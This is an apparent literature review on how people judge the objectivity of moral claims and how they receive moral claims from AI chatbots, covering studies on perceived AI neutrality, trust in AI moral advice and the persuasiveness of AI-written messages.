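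Pölzler concludes that these questions at best separate people who think moral statements can be true or false from non-cognitivists, who think they can't. If so, 62% of the answers in Goodwin and Darley's first experiment and 47% in their second were non-cognitivist, which would make a technical philosophical view surprisingly popular among undergraduates. It seems more likely that many students who ticked "an opinion or attitude" had no theory of moral language in mind and only meant that people differ about abortion.

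People may also call a moral claim true just to express agreement with it. If someone asks the user whether it is true that finders may keep cash, she may say yes simply because she thinks they're allowed to. Her answer then shows what she thinks about keeping cash, but not what she thinks moral truth is. This could explain many of the answers that researchers counted as objectivist. It can't explain all the results, since many of Goodwin and Darley's students firmly agreed that racial discrimination is wrong but called that claim an opinion.

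### A redesigned questionnaire

Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, tried to remove these ambiguities by offering people more answer choices and teaching them what the questions meant. They recruited 172 online workers and students in the United States and kept 117 after excluding people who failed attention checks, rushed, or copied their explanations from websites.

Participants first read how a moral claim, such as that eating meat is wrong, differs from a claim about the nature of morality. They practised telling the two apart, and anyone who made mistakes read the explanation again. Participants were also asked to set their own moral views aside.

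The abstract tasks were about morality in general. In one, participants chose a metaphor that described moral facts as discoveries, commands from God, inventions of cultures, inventions of individuals, or illusions. In another, they chose what morality most resembles from a list that included science, religion, social convention and personal taste. They also chose between short statements of philosophical theories and interpreted a disagreement about an unspecified act. In the concrete tasks, they interpreted disagreements about particular claims, such as the claim that men who violently punish their children are cruel. Each participant saw only the claims they had classified as moral.

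The disagreement question had up to three rounds, and only people who said one side was right and the other wrong went on to the next round. The table shows how Pölzler and Wright classified the answers.

| Two people from the same culture | Two people from different cultures, each in line with their own | Two people under different commands from God | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is right | One is right | One is right | Objectivist |
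| One is right | One is right | Both are right | Morality depends on God |
| One is right | Both are right | | Cultural relativist |
| Both are right | | | Individual subjectivist |
| Both are wrong | | | Error theorist |
| Neither is right or wrong | | | Non-cognitivist |

Under this scheme, 87% of answers to the abstract tasks and 92% of answers to the concrete tasks were non-objectivist. These figures come from Pölzler and Wright's review, which counts the view that morality depends on God's will as non-objectivist. Their original paper gives 77% and 89% because it counts that view as objectivist, allowing objective moral facts to depend on God but on no one else. Both sets of figures differ sharply from the second Princeton experiment, where people treated ethical statements as nearly factual. Half the participants gave consistently non-objectivist answers, and nobody gave consistently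 objectivist ones.

Pölzler and Wright rescored the concrete tasks as earlier researchers would have, counting everyone who said "one is right" in the first round as an objectivist. The share of objectivist answers rose from 11% under their own scoring to 40%, so the older disagreement measures probably misclassified many cultural relativists as objectivists.

Some of the other results are hard to take at face value. When asked about two people from the same culture who disagree about whether racial discrimination in hiring is wrong, participants said in 35% of their answers that both people are right. Perhaps a third of these Americans are subjectivists about racism, but they may instead have meant that everyone is entitled to an opinion.

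The questionnaire also favored non-objectivism. Three of the four answers in the first round led directly to a non-objectivist classification, so someone who answered at random would have been classified as a non-objectivist at least 75% of the time. Pölzler and Wright acknowledge the imbalance, but think it is hard to avoid because there are more ways to deny objectivism than to affirm it. They also report that in a separate study, people gave mostly objectivist answers to the same kind of question about science, which random answering would not produce.

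### Existing views or new ones

The survey took 45 minutes on average, and much of that was in effect a philosophy lesson. The lesson may have helped people express a view they already had, or they may have formed one during the survey.

Pölzler and Wright suggest that ordinary people may have no definite intuitions about moral objectivity without some reflection and teaching, because the subject is so abstract. But they believe their participants ended up with real views. Participants' written explanations mostly fitted the answers they had chosen, and many wrote that morality comes from culture and personal conviction. Participants also gave mostly non-objectivist answers even about the claims they agreed with most strongly and thought most widely accepted, so they weren't just reporting confidence or consensus.

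These points support the view that participants had opinions by the end of the survey, but not that they had them at the start. Better evidence comes from later research that, according to Pölzler and Wright, gave much the same results without attaching explanations to the answers to the disagreement question. That makes it less likely that the explanations produced the non-objectivism, though it doesn't show that people would have thought about the matter if nobody had asked.

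How much participants learned is also doubtful. Before the truth-aptness questions, they practised deciding which sentences can be true or false. On the first attempt, online workers classified only 48% correctly and students only 20%, although most participants corrected their mistakes when they tried again.

Some philosophers would reply that explicit opinions are irrelevant. Enoch, for example, gives very little weight to the relativism that many sophomores profess. He cares about what people commit themselves to, perhaps without realising it, when they argue about right and wrong. The user might tick "both are right" on a questionnaire and still argue with the chatbot as though one of them had to be wrong.

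Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra looked for commitments of this sort in *Moral progress, knowledge and error* by testing whether people believe that objective moral progress, knowledge and error are possible. Participants mostly did not. They saw all three as less objective in morality than in science, and as only slightly more objective, if at all, than in matters of convention or preference. The same was true of philosophers and philosophy students. The result about error bears directly on the wallet case, because an objectivist who felt corrected would think she had made an objective moral error. But the participants were still answering questions, so their responses are not quite the unspoken commitments Enoch has in mind.

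### A test of implicit associations

In *Implicit Metaethical Intuitions*, Wagner, Pölzler and Wright (2021) tried to avoid relying on people's stated opinions by using an implicit association test. The 213 participants sorted words with two keys. In one round, moral words such as "injustice" shared a key with words for personal preferences, such as "favorite food", and scientific words, such as "reliable methods", had the other. In another round, moral and scientific words shared a key. If participants sorted faster when moral and preference words shared a key, the researchers inferred that they associated morality more closely with preference than with science. A second version of the test replaced preferences with social conventions, such as table manners.

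Participants associated morality more closely with preference and convention than with science. The scores were 0.37 for preference and 0.52 for convention, where zero means no difference. The researchers regard these scores as moderate.

Wagner and colleagues found that people's verbal answers about objectivism were unrelated to their results on the sorting test, though they had expected people who gave objectivist answers to have more objectivist results. People also associated "rape" and "genocide" with preference and convention, as they did other moral words. The researchers had expected these two words to be closer to science than the others.

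Participants are unlikely to think, even deep down, that genocide is wrong only in the way that bad table manners are. Wagner and colleagues offer another explanation, that morality, manners and tastes all concern how people live, while many of the scientific words concerned research methods. They recommend reading the scores, for now, as showing which groups of words seem related in meaning. On that reading, the test provides little evidence about whether people think moral claims are objectively true. It does somewhat weaken the case that people who profess relativism are secretly objectivists, because the researchers looked for hidden objectivism and found none.

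### What participants thought the question was

In *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, Bush and Moss (2020) argue that most participants don't understand these questions the way researchers intend. Goodwin and Darley had asked their students why the other person disagreed with them, and discarded only seven of the 102 answers because the student had not taken the disagreement at face value. Bush and Moss reread 100 of the explanations. By their count, 41% clearly attributed the disagreement to different moral views, 44% attributed it to something else, and 15% were unclear. One student thought the other person must have had in mind extreme circumstances in which robbing a bank would not be wrong, so the two may agree completely about morality.

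The percentages come from one author's coding, and some of the judgments were probably close. Even so, the gap between 7% and 44% is too large for careless reading alone to explain. Bush and Moss were stricter about what counts as understanding the question.

Better evidence that people misunderstand the question comes from disagreements that aren't about morality. In research by Beebe that Bush and Moss discuss, 45% of Americans said two people could both be correct if they disagreed about whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday. The figures in China, Poland and Ecuador were similar. Hardly anybody can believe that Caesar both drank wine that day and didn't. People presumably meant that either person might be right, since nobody knows. When the disagreement was about whether New York is further north than Los Angeles, only 8% said both could be correct.

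If people also answer moral questions in this way, "both can be correct" may mean only that they aren't sure who is right. That could explain why objectivist answers are more common on issues where people agree, even if nobody thinks agreement makes a moral claim true. People feel able to say who is wrong about an issue like bank robbery, where almost everyone agrees, but not about euthanasia. The user who ticks "both can be correct" about the wallet might then be an objectivist with doubts, which would make her more open to correction than someone who ticks "surely mistaken".

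Plainer language doesn't solve the problem. Bush and Moss asked 57 Americans online what it means to say that moral truth is objective. At most three gave the meaning researchers have in mind, and about 40% gave something closer to the opposite, such as that everyone has different views of what is moral. Others thought it meant being unbiased, which is another valid meaning of the word.

Bush and Moss are also wary of training participants, because researchers then learn what people would think if they began to study philosophy. They recommend interviews and closer attention to people's own explanations. In another paper, Moss argues that surveys can't detect some plausible views about morality that people could describe in interviews.

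A more radical possibility is that people often have no view about whether morality is objective. Bush's dissertation, *Schrödinger's Categories: The Indeterminacy of Folk Metaethics* (2023), and Pölzler and Wright's review both raise this worry. Just as someone can use the word "yesterday" without having a theory of time, someone can understand a question about two people who disagree, and answer it sincerely, without having such a view.

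The possibility that people have no view is harder to test than misunderstanding, because a person with no view will usually still answer when asked. Large changes in people's answers when a question is reworded would be some evidence that they have no view. Such changes have appeared in the research so far, but people with stable views who misread some of the questions would produce them too.

### Objectivist answers as signals

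People may also choose an answer partly because of what others will infer about them from it. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, propose that an objectivist answer signals that a person won't tolerate disagreement about an issue, while a relativist answer signals that they will. That might explain why people are more objectivist when most others share their view, since signaling intolerance of disagreement then pleases many people and offends few.

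Participants in their studies interpreted the answers this way. In one study, 440 people evaluated imaginary respondents who agreed or disagreed with them about moral issues. Participants expected objectivists to be more likely than relativists to think badly of anyone who disagreed with them, whether or not the objectivist shared the participant's view. They rated objectivists as having better moral character than relativists when the respondent agreed with them, and worse when the respondent disagreed.

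In another study, 352 people gave their honest answer about an issue, then the answers that would make them look good to someone who agreed with them and to someone who didn't. They chose relativism more often to impress an opponent and less often to impress an ally. When facing an opponent, 67% thought it more important to appear tolerant than committed, compared with 21% for an ally.

But people who know how to make a good impression may not be trying to make one in a survey. In the last study, Moss and colleagues told some of the 1,094 participants that a person who agreed or disagreed with them would evaluate their answers. This made no reliable difference to how many gave relativist answers. The researchers suspect that people don't much care what an anonymous stranger online thinks of them. That is plausible, but they have yet to show that reputation affects people's answers when nobody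 has told them to impress anyone.

Moss and colleagues emphasise that the signalling account is also compatible with sincere belief. Someone may refuse to tolerate disagreement about cruelty because she thinks it is a fact that cruelty is wrong. The account is a problem mainly for researchers who want to infer a belief about moral truth directly from an answer.

### Whether pluralism survives

Pluralists can point out that, in study after study, people's answers vary from one moral issue to another. Bush and Moss reply that repeating a study with a question people misunderstand only reproduces the misunderstanding. That seems right, so pluralists need evidence from questions that people understand.

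The study by Wagner and colleagues, which also asked participants for their explicit views, provides some evidence on this question. On its disagreement question, people counted as objectivists only if they said that just one side was correct both within a culture and between cultures, which excludes cultural relativists. On this measure, 79% of answers about science were objectivist, compared with 45% about morality and 5% about personal preference. Answers varied widely between moral issues. Across three kinds of question, about 67% of answers about whether rape is wrong were objectivist, compared with about 22% for both whether we have a duty to help the needy and whether Martin Luther King was admirably brave.

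Pölzler and Wright's redesigned study had no statement as extreme as the one about rape. They accept that this may partly explain why they found so little objectivism, along with the reflection they demanded and the people they excluded. They still think most of the variation in their study was *within* non-objectivism, with people treating moral truth as depending partly on their own beliefs and partly on their culture's. Together, the two studies suggest that people are objectivists mainly about atrocities, which is a weaker form of pluralism than the Princeton results implied.

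The result about rape could still reflect emphasis, though, because someone appalled by the question may pick whichever answer sounds most like a condemnation. To rule that out, researchers would need a claim that people regard as objective but don't feel strongly about, and I know of no clear example in these studies.

Bush and Moss allow that even if people can't separate objective truth from universal agreement or from having a definite answer, they may still feel that some moral questions are more like whether the earth is flat, and others more like whether chocolate is tasty. This vague feeling would fall short of the objectivism philosophers are looking for, but it might be enough to give the user the sense that the question about the cash has a right answer, which she needs in order to feel corrected.

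### What the user's answer could mean

On the most straightforward reading, the user who ticked "surely mistaken" believes there is a moral fact about the cash and that she knows it. When the chatbot contradicts her, she will think one of them has the fact wrong. If she concludes that she does, she can feel corrected about morality much as she would about the law.

If she was only being emphatic, her answer reflects how sure she is that finders may keep cash. A researcher could use it to predict that the chatbot will have trouble changing her mind, but not whether a change would feel to her like correcting an error or like a change of heart. If "objectivists" resisted a chatbot's moral claims, the reason might be only that they were confident. The researcher would have to measure confidence separately to distinguish its effect from that of objectivism.

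She may also have had no view about moral truth until the question made her form one. If so, the chatbot's wording could also lead her to form a view. "You were mistaken" implies that there is a right answer about the cash, while "I see it differently" does not, and she might go along with either. An experimenter who asked about objectivism before the conversation could then create the belief whose effect the experiment was meant to measure. To check for this, the experimenter could ask half the users beforehand and the other half only afterwards, and see whether the early question changed how they took the chatbot's reply.

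## Why a moral claim from an AI can look like neutral information

In most experiments so far, participants faced disagreement from other people. When a chatbot contradicts the user about the wallet, she has two further reasons to take "keeping the cash would be wrong" as information. She may think that a machine has no stake in the matter and no side to take, and the chatbot may say it in the same even tone it uses to give the address of the lost property office. A chatbot user encounters this source and this wording together, but most experiments vary one and hold the other fixed.

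### A source without a side

*Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with a little over 2,000 people in total. Participants received a message that argued against their own view on a political issue, and only the stated author varied. Those who thought an AI had written the message saw its source as less biased, more informative and less intent on changing their minds (lower in *persuasive intent*).

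The messages in the first two experiments were about universal healthcare. In one, 457 people read a message that supposedly came from either ChatGPT or another participant. In the other, 449 people read one from either ChatGPT or an expert on the topic. The table gives the average ratings.

| Supposed source | Bias | Informativeness | Persuasive intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (first experiment) | 4.14 | 6.16 | 5.17 |
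| Another participant | 4.64 | 5.30 | 5.59 |
| ChatGPT (second experiment) | 4.21 | 6.35 | 5.26 |
| Expert | 5.06 | 5.82 | 6.54 |

All the differences between ChatGPT and the human sources were statistically reliable. The largest was in persuasive intent, where the expert scored 1.28 points higher than ChatGPT. Expertise evidently didn't make a person seem neutral, perhaps because an expert who argues against your view of healthcare sounds like an advocate. Participants still thought ChatGPT had some wish to persuade them, and its score was less than half a point below the other participant's.

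In the remaining experiments, 529 people read a message about vaccination from either Bard (Google's chatbot at the time) or a social media influencer, and 665 read one about gun control from either PaLM 2 (another Google model) or an advocacy group. Participants felt more receptive to the opposing view and more willing to share the message when it came from the AI. In the gun control experiment, they also felt somewhat warmer towards people on the other side (40.5 against 36.0 on a "feeling thermometer"). But we expect influencers and advocacy groups to promote an agenda, and an AI can do better than them without seeming very neutral, so the comparisons with the expert and the other participant are more informative.

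It is hard to say how moral these issues were. Someone can oppose universal healthcare because she predicts long waits, or because she holds the moral view that making people pay for each other's treatment is unfair. Participants rated the source as a whole, so they may have thought of the AI as neutral about waiting times without considering whether it could be neutral about fairness.

The chatbot's advantage may also depend on which human it is compared with. In Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*, Tormala explains the results by saying we assume an opponent is uninformed, biased and trying to win the argument. If that is right, the advantage should shrink when the human isn't an opponent. This fits a study of health advice described in PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, in which participants did not see AI sources as less biased than a human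 nurse, although the researchers had expected them to. Without the chatbot, the user with the wallet would probably ask a friend or somebody at the police station. Neither is an opponent, so the chatbot may seem no more neutral to her than they would.

### Warnings of bias

Lu and colleagues measured how biased people thought the AI was but didn't change that perception directly, so they can't show that seeming unbiased made people receptive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, came closer to testing this by warning some people about the chatbot before they talked to it.

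Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six views that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed one of these views with ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, in a three-round conversation. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the economists' position while remaining truthful. A control group saw no warning. Two other groups read a warning that ChatGPT's training data was skewed towards sources favorable to the party they opposed, and one of these groups also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, with a leading politician from that party.

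Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the warning with the photograph, it fell by 0.86 points, so that warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The milder warning reduced persuasion by 23%. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, 34% of those who got no warning reversed their view completely, compared with 22% of those who got the warning with the photograph.

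A fourth group read that AI models can be biased in no particular direction and that their developers try to correct this. Both partisan warnings weakened persuasion reliably more than this general one. Persuasion apparently depended much more on which side people thought the chatbot was on than on whether they thought it was perfect.

The researchers also used a language model to compare the transcripts. People who had seen the stronger warning wrote and argued more than the control group, and showed little sign of dismissing the chatbot or losing interest. They treated it more like an opponent in a debate. A user who does this seems less likely to feel corrected, though the researchers didn't ask these participants whether they felt that way.

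The warning reduced the chatbot's persuasive power by about a quarter, but this may understate how much perceived neutrality matters, because the warning can't have convinced everybody. The study was also limited to economics, where the chatbot could appeal to a consensus among experts. Most contested moral questions have no comparable consensus. I would guess that suspicions of bias reduce persuasion more on those questions, because a user who can't check the answer has little to go on except the motives she attributes to the source, but the opposite is possible.

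Partisan bias hardly comes up when a user asks a chatbot about a lost wallet, but it would if the user asked about abortion or immigration. DiGiuseppe and Robison point out that American politicians increasingly question whether chatbots are neutral, with Donald Trump calling AI "woke" and prominent Democrats worrying about bias against social groups. If such complaints catch on, people could come to see the same chatbot as neutral on lost wallets but partisan on immigration.

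### Less trust on moral questions

People can see a source as unbiased but still unqualified. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people trust AI less than humans for moral advice, even when the advice is identical. Their four preregistered studies had 2,604 participants in total, and the first two are the most relevant here.

In the first study, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find everyone hiding in a cellar. Participants gave their own view and then read an advisor's recommendation. Half always saw human experts, and the other half always saw artificial moral advisors. Some recommendations were utilitarian, meaning they favored whatever would have the best consequences overall, and others rejected the killing on principle. Each recommendation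 came with a short reason beginning "An important principle in ethics is", whether the advisor was human or artificial.

Participants trusted the AI advisors less than the human ones, were less willing to trust them on other issues, and said they would blame a person more for following the AI's advice. The second study, with 1,030 people, found the same after replacing some of the dilemmas with gentler ones, such as whether to give money to an effective overseas charity or towards a guide dog for a child at one's son's school. The gap in trust wasn't large (standardised coefficients of 0.12 in the first study and 0.29 in the second), but it remained after Myers and Everett allowed for whether participants agreed with the advice.

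Even participants who agreed with the AI expected to disagree with it in future more than with a human advisor. They seem to have suspected it was right by luck. That would limit how much one good answer about a wallet adds to a chatbot's authority on the next moral question.

Participants in the second study were also more surprised when an AI gave advice that wasn't utilitarian. People apparently expect machines to add up the consequences. This counts somewhat against the idea that AI looks neutral, since utilitarianism is a moral position that many people reject. A user who expects a chatbot to be utilitarian could take "keeping the cash would be wrong" as the product of a particular moral outlook. Or she may see adding up consequences as simple arithmetic rather than a moral outlook.

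One result favors the second possibility. After accounting for agreement, participants held it against a human advisor more than an AI when the advisor recommended killing one person for the sake of others. Myers and Everett suggest that people expected such advice from the AI, and that AI advisors might therefore be able to raise options that a human would be reluctant to voice. Such advice reveals something about a person's character, but it may sound more like the result of a calculation when it comes from a machine.

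These findings seem to contradict those of Lu and colleagues, who found that participants rated ChatGPT better than an expert. Some of the difference is probably because the expert in the healthcare experiment argued against the participants' own view, whereas the experts in the dilemmas offered advice of the kind people seek out. The questions also differed. Lu and colleagues asked about bias, knowledge and intent to persuade, while Myers and Everett asked how trustworthy the advisor was. An advisor can seem unbiased and uninterested in persuading anyone without seeming trustworthy on moral questions.

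Earlier research that Myers and Everett cite suggests that people distrust AI with moral decisions because they think it has no inner experience. If so, the chatbot's detachment may lead the user both to think it impartial, because it has no use for the cash, and to doubt that it understands the loss.

### Rating a text and trusting its source

When people don't know who wrote a piece of moral advice, they often like an AI's at least as much as a human's. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the AI's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*,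 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and the two sources did not differ significantly only on nuance.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that participants in studies of this kind didn't know which advice came from the AI, so they could only judge the "trustworthiness" of the text. The finding therefore doesn't show that people trust AI more than an ethicist.

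Meincke and colleagues compared the two kinds of judgment by giving dilemmas from the same column to 642 people in three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. The second group read Appiah's advice and GPT-4's, each labelled with its source, and chose the more useful. The third group did the same without the labels.

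| What participants saw | What they chose | Share choosing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whom they would rather ask | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with sources | The more useful advice | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without sources | The more useful advice | 53.7% |

The last two rows give the clean comparison because only the labels differ. The AI did about seven percentage points worse when participants knew the source. The larger jump, from 27% to 47%, is harder to interpret because participants in the second group had seen the advice and were also answering a question about usefulness instead of one about whom to ask. Meincke and colleagues count the change of question as a limitation, but it also illustrates how differently people can answer the two questions.

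A user might find the chatbot's reply about the wallet very well put and still never consider asking it whether to leave her husband, because rating a text and choosing a source rely on different information. She can rate a text by seeing whether its reasons persuade her, regardless of who wrote it. But to choose a source she has to predict advice she hasn't seen, so she relies on what she thinks AI is like. She may also consider who will be held responsible if the advice turns out badly.

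What the chatbot writes should affect which judgment matters more. If it only asserts that keeping the cash would be wrong, she has little text to rate, so accepting the claim would be moral deference. The low trust Myers and Everett found may therefore protect people better from bare moral assertions than from moral arguments, although participants in their studies did read a one-sentence reason.

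The pattern also appears outside morality. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarizes earlier persuasion research as showing that people tend to receive AI-written messages well until they learn the source, and then prefer human ones. But people who prefer a human source can still be persuaded by an AI-written message. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested whether a label would make such messages less persuasive and found that it did not.

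### Guessing who wrote it

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) studied agreement and beliefs about the source together. (Qian works at Google DeepMind.) They collected yes-or-no answers, with reasons, to 60 scenarios from people and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Some scenarios had no moral content, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were impersonal moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. The hardest were personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

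Another 230 people then judged about 45 answers each. They guessed whether a human or an AI had written each answer, earning a five-cent bonus per correct guess, and said whether they agreed with its verdict and its reason. They guessed correctly 64% of the time for the older model's set of answers and 71% for the newer model's.

Participants agreed less with answers they *believed* an AI had written, in all three kinds of scenario. But when the researchers sorted the answers by their real source, participants preferred the AI's answers in the personal dilemmas, the hardest moral questions, though they tended to attribute the answers they liked to humans. They preferred the human answers in the scenarios without moral content and had no reliable preference in the impersonal dilemmas.

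Garcia and colleagues think that people favor their own kind, and that believing an answer to be human makes it more acceptable. But the researchers didn't assign participants' beliefs about who wrote each answer. A participant who finds an answer cold may conclude both that it is wrong and that a machine wrote it. The study gives some reason to suspect this, because participants were more likely to disagree with answers containing words such as "lives" and "save", which are common when someone weighs up costs and benefits, and also more likely to suspect that an AI wrote them. The models weren't more utilitarian than the human writers. The same problem affects an opposite finding in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, where debaters who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position than those who thought it was human. Believing this may have made them easier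 to persuade, or they may have guessed that their opponent was an AI because it had argued better than they had.

The preference for AI answers in personal dilemmas was also reliable only for the newer of the two models, and the bias against supposed AI answers in those dilemmas only for the older one. Both models are now several generations out of date. Garcia and colleagues expect the bias based on belief to outlast the others because it depends on how people see AI rather than on how a particular model writes, but they acknowledge that this needs testing.

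### Facts, logic and a calm voice

The studies of labels kept the words the same. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) did roughly the reverse, comparing messages by AI and by people without telling readers who wrote them. In two of the three experiments, Americans read a message supporting a public smoking ban or an assault weapons ban. GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 wrote some of the messages, and members of the public wrote others. The models and the people were all asked to persuade the reader, and in the smoking experiment the most persuasive human writer stood to win $100.

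The AI's messages moved support for the policies by two to four points on a scale from 0 to 100, about as much as the human messages did. When asked who had written the AI's messages, only about one in twenty participants in the gun control experiment said an AI. Readers still rated the supposed writers of the AI's messages as better informed, more logical and less angry, and the human writers as more given to storytelling. Ratings of how moral and how warm the writers were didn't reliably differ.

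A statistical analysis linked these impressions to persuasion. The AI's messages seemed to gain a little persuasiveness from appearing factual and evidence-based (0.40 points), logical (0.38) and dispassionate (0.28), while the human messages gained from seeming unique and original. As Bai and colleagues say, this kind of analysis can't establish causes. A reader who has already been persuaded may be more inclined to call an argument logical. The researchers also found clear differences in style in the texts themselves when they counted words and scored the language by computer.

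| Feature of the text | AI messages | Human messages |
|---|---|---|
| Score for analytic language | 82.8 | 58.9 |
| Score for sounding honest and genuine | 7.5 | 30.0 |
| "I" and similar words (% of words) | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| "We" and similar words (% of words) | 2.57 | 1.47 |

These messages were written to persuade, yet readers saw their author as calm and factual. Nearly all of them thought the author was human, so this impression must have come from the writing and not from ideas about machines. Readers also rated the policies as more ethical after reading the messages, by about three points out of 100, though the human messages had the same effect. So a message can affect a moral evaluation while seeming factual and logical. However, the messages were about policy and date from 2022, and the results don't show that readers mistook a moral claim for a factual one.

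The near absence of "I" seems especially relevant to moral claims. "I think keeping the cash would be wrong" reminds the user that this is someone's opinion and that she might hold another. "Keeping the cash would be wrong" has the same grammar as "the office closes at five" and doesn't mention anyone's opinion. A subjectivist would say that this still reports an attitude, but the wording doesn't draw attention to it. The AI's frequent use of "we" makes its claims less neutral, because a sentence like "We owe it to our children" assumes that the reader already shares the commitment.

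There is little evidence, though, that leaving out "I" makes people accept a moral claim. In the study by Garcia and colleagues, using the first person made participants more likely to think a human had written an answer, but in the original sets of answers it didn't predict whether they agreed with the answer. Length and spelling mistakes affected guesses about the author in the same way, and they didn't predict agreement either.

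Another part of that study suggests that style matters more than this. The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite the older model's answers to look human, making them shorter and simpler and adding some spelling mistakes. In the personal dilemmas, participants no longer leaned towards the AI's answers. Garcia and colleagues take this as a sign that linguistic quality influences how acceptable a moral judgment seems. That is plausible, but each rewritten answer was limited to one or two short sentences totalling fewer than 120 characters, so the rewriting must also have removed some of the reasons.

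Earlier research has raised the same question of style or substance. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults who did not know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations higher than those written by people. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that this was largely because of style, and notes that the human answers came from university undergraduates. Meincke and colleagues reduced the problem by giving GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing to imitate, but they also say that their participants were judging substance and delivery together.

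An impersonal style doesn't always help. In four of the dilemmas that Meincke and colleagues used, people who had read the AI's advice chose the AI less often than people who hadn't. These were relatively unemotional cases, such as whether one may move unattended beach gear. Appiah had told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. If that explains the result, a user who asks a simple moral question may find a verdict more useful than a careful survey of considerations.

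A chatbot can also seem fair by mentioning the other side. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, a study of health misinformation, found that people endorsed a correction slightly more when it acknowledged a counterargument and then refuted it than when it only gave the facts. It is unknown whether this carries over to moral claims. If it does, users might agree more with "some people would say finders keepers, but the owner may need that money for rent" than with a flat statement that keeping the cash is wrong. The longer reply sounds more balanced and gives the user a reason she can assess. But it mentions the opposing view only to reject it, so it takes a side as firmly as the flat statement does.

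## Whether belief in moral truth makes people readier to be corrected by an AI

If the user believes there is a fact about whether the finder may keep the cash, she might be readier to accept the chatbot's reply, since there is something she could have got wrong. Or she might be less ready to accept it, since she thinks she already knows the fact.

Goodwin and Darley described both possibilities at the end of their first paper. They took the hopeful one from the philosopher Snare, who argued that objectivists should be more willing to listen. An objectivist thinks there is a moral truth to discover, so an opponent might teach her something, whereas a subjectivist can keep his preferences whatever he hears. Goodwin and Darley thought this was idealized. They suspected that objectivists actually listen less, and that disputes over basic values get harder to settle when each side thinks it has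 the truth. They hadn't tested either hypothesis, but one detail of their results bears on both.

### Forty-nine answers out of fifty

Half of the 100 answers about ethics in the first experiment got the top score for objectivism. In 49 of those 50, the student said that the other person was surely mistaken. In the remaining one, the student allowed that the mistake might be their own. In the second experiment, students said in every top-scoring answer that the other person was mistaken.

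These students don't seem ready to be corrected, but they were answering about views they held strongly, mostly about cheating and violent crime. Few people would begin to doubt their view on hearing that a stranger approves of robbing a bank to pay for a holiday, and we wouldn't call them closed-minded for that, any more than we would someone who still believed Boston was north of Los Angeles after hearing that a stranger disagreed.

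The answer options may also have exaggerated the students' certainty. None of the ready-made answers said that one of the two was mistaken and that it was probably the other person. Students could choose "other" and explain, as they did in 11 of the 100 answers about ethics, but someone who was 95% sure may have ticked "surely mistaken" instead. The students also learned only that an earlier participant disagreed, whereas a chatbot usually gives some reason.

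The figures also don't show that non-objectivists are more willing to change their minds, because a student who said that neither person had to be mistaken wasn't admitting to an error either.

### Intolerance and arguing to win

Other research does suggest that people are less tolerant of those who disagree with them on issues they treat as objective. Several studies by Wright and colleagues found this in both attitudes and behavior. Pölzler and Wright count it among the field's stably replicated results, and argue that intolerance of a practice leads people to see it as objectively wrong, which in turn makes them less tolerant. They also list studies in which objectivists were less open to new experiences and worse at considering alternative possibilities.

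Goodwin and Darley's 2012 paper links objectivism to a more "closed" response to disagreement. Participants were more uncomfortable with people who disagreed with them about a claim they saw as objective. *Exploring Metaethical Commitments* reports that participants also judged these people less moral and found it harder to imagine interacting with them. Arvan (2017) argues that thinking of moral truths as things to be discovered is a substantial cause of group polarization. He derives this from three existing theories of polarization, so it is a prediction that still needs testing.

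It isn't clear that any of this applies to chatbots. Disliking someone for her view is different from being unable to learn from her, though the two probably go together. Much of the hostility also seems to be about the other person's character and whether one would want her company. A user might not want to share a flat with someone who thinks differently about other people's money, but she doesn't have to live with a chatbot. If she doesn't think of it as having a moral character, she may also have less reason to resent being contradicted by it.

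The direction of influence is also uncertain, because the way people argue can change how objective a question seems to them. Fisher, Knobe and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of social interaction on intuitions of objectivity and subjectivity*, recruited 130 people online and paired them with opponents on controversial topics such as abortion. Each pair had three four-minute conversations in a private chat room. The researchers described the conversations to some pairs as highly competitive and told them to try to outperform each other. They described them to the other pairs as highly cooperative and told them to learn as much as they could. After each conversation, participants privately rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one side must be wrong.

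Those who argued to win averaged 4.24 on objectivism, and those who argued to learn averaged 3.39. Another 100 people, who rated the topics without discussing them, averaged 4.44, about the same as those who argued to win. So arguing to learn made people less objectivist, while arguing to win seems to have had little effect.

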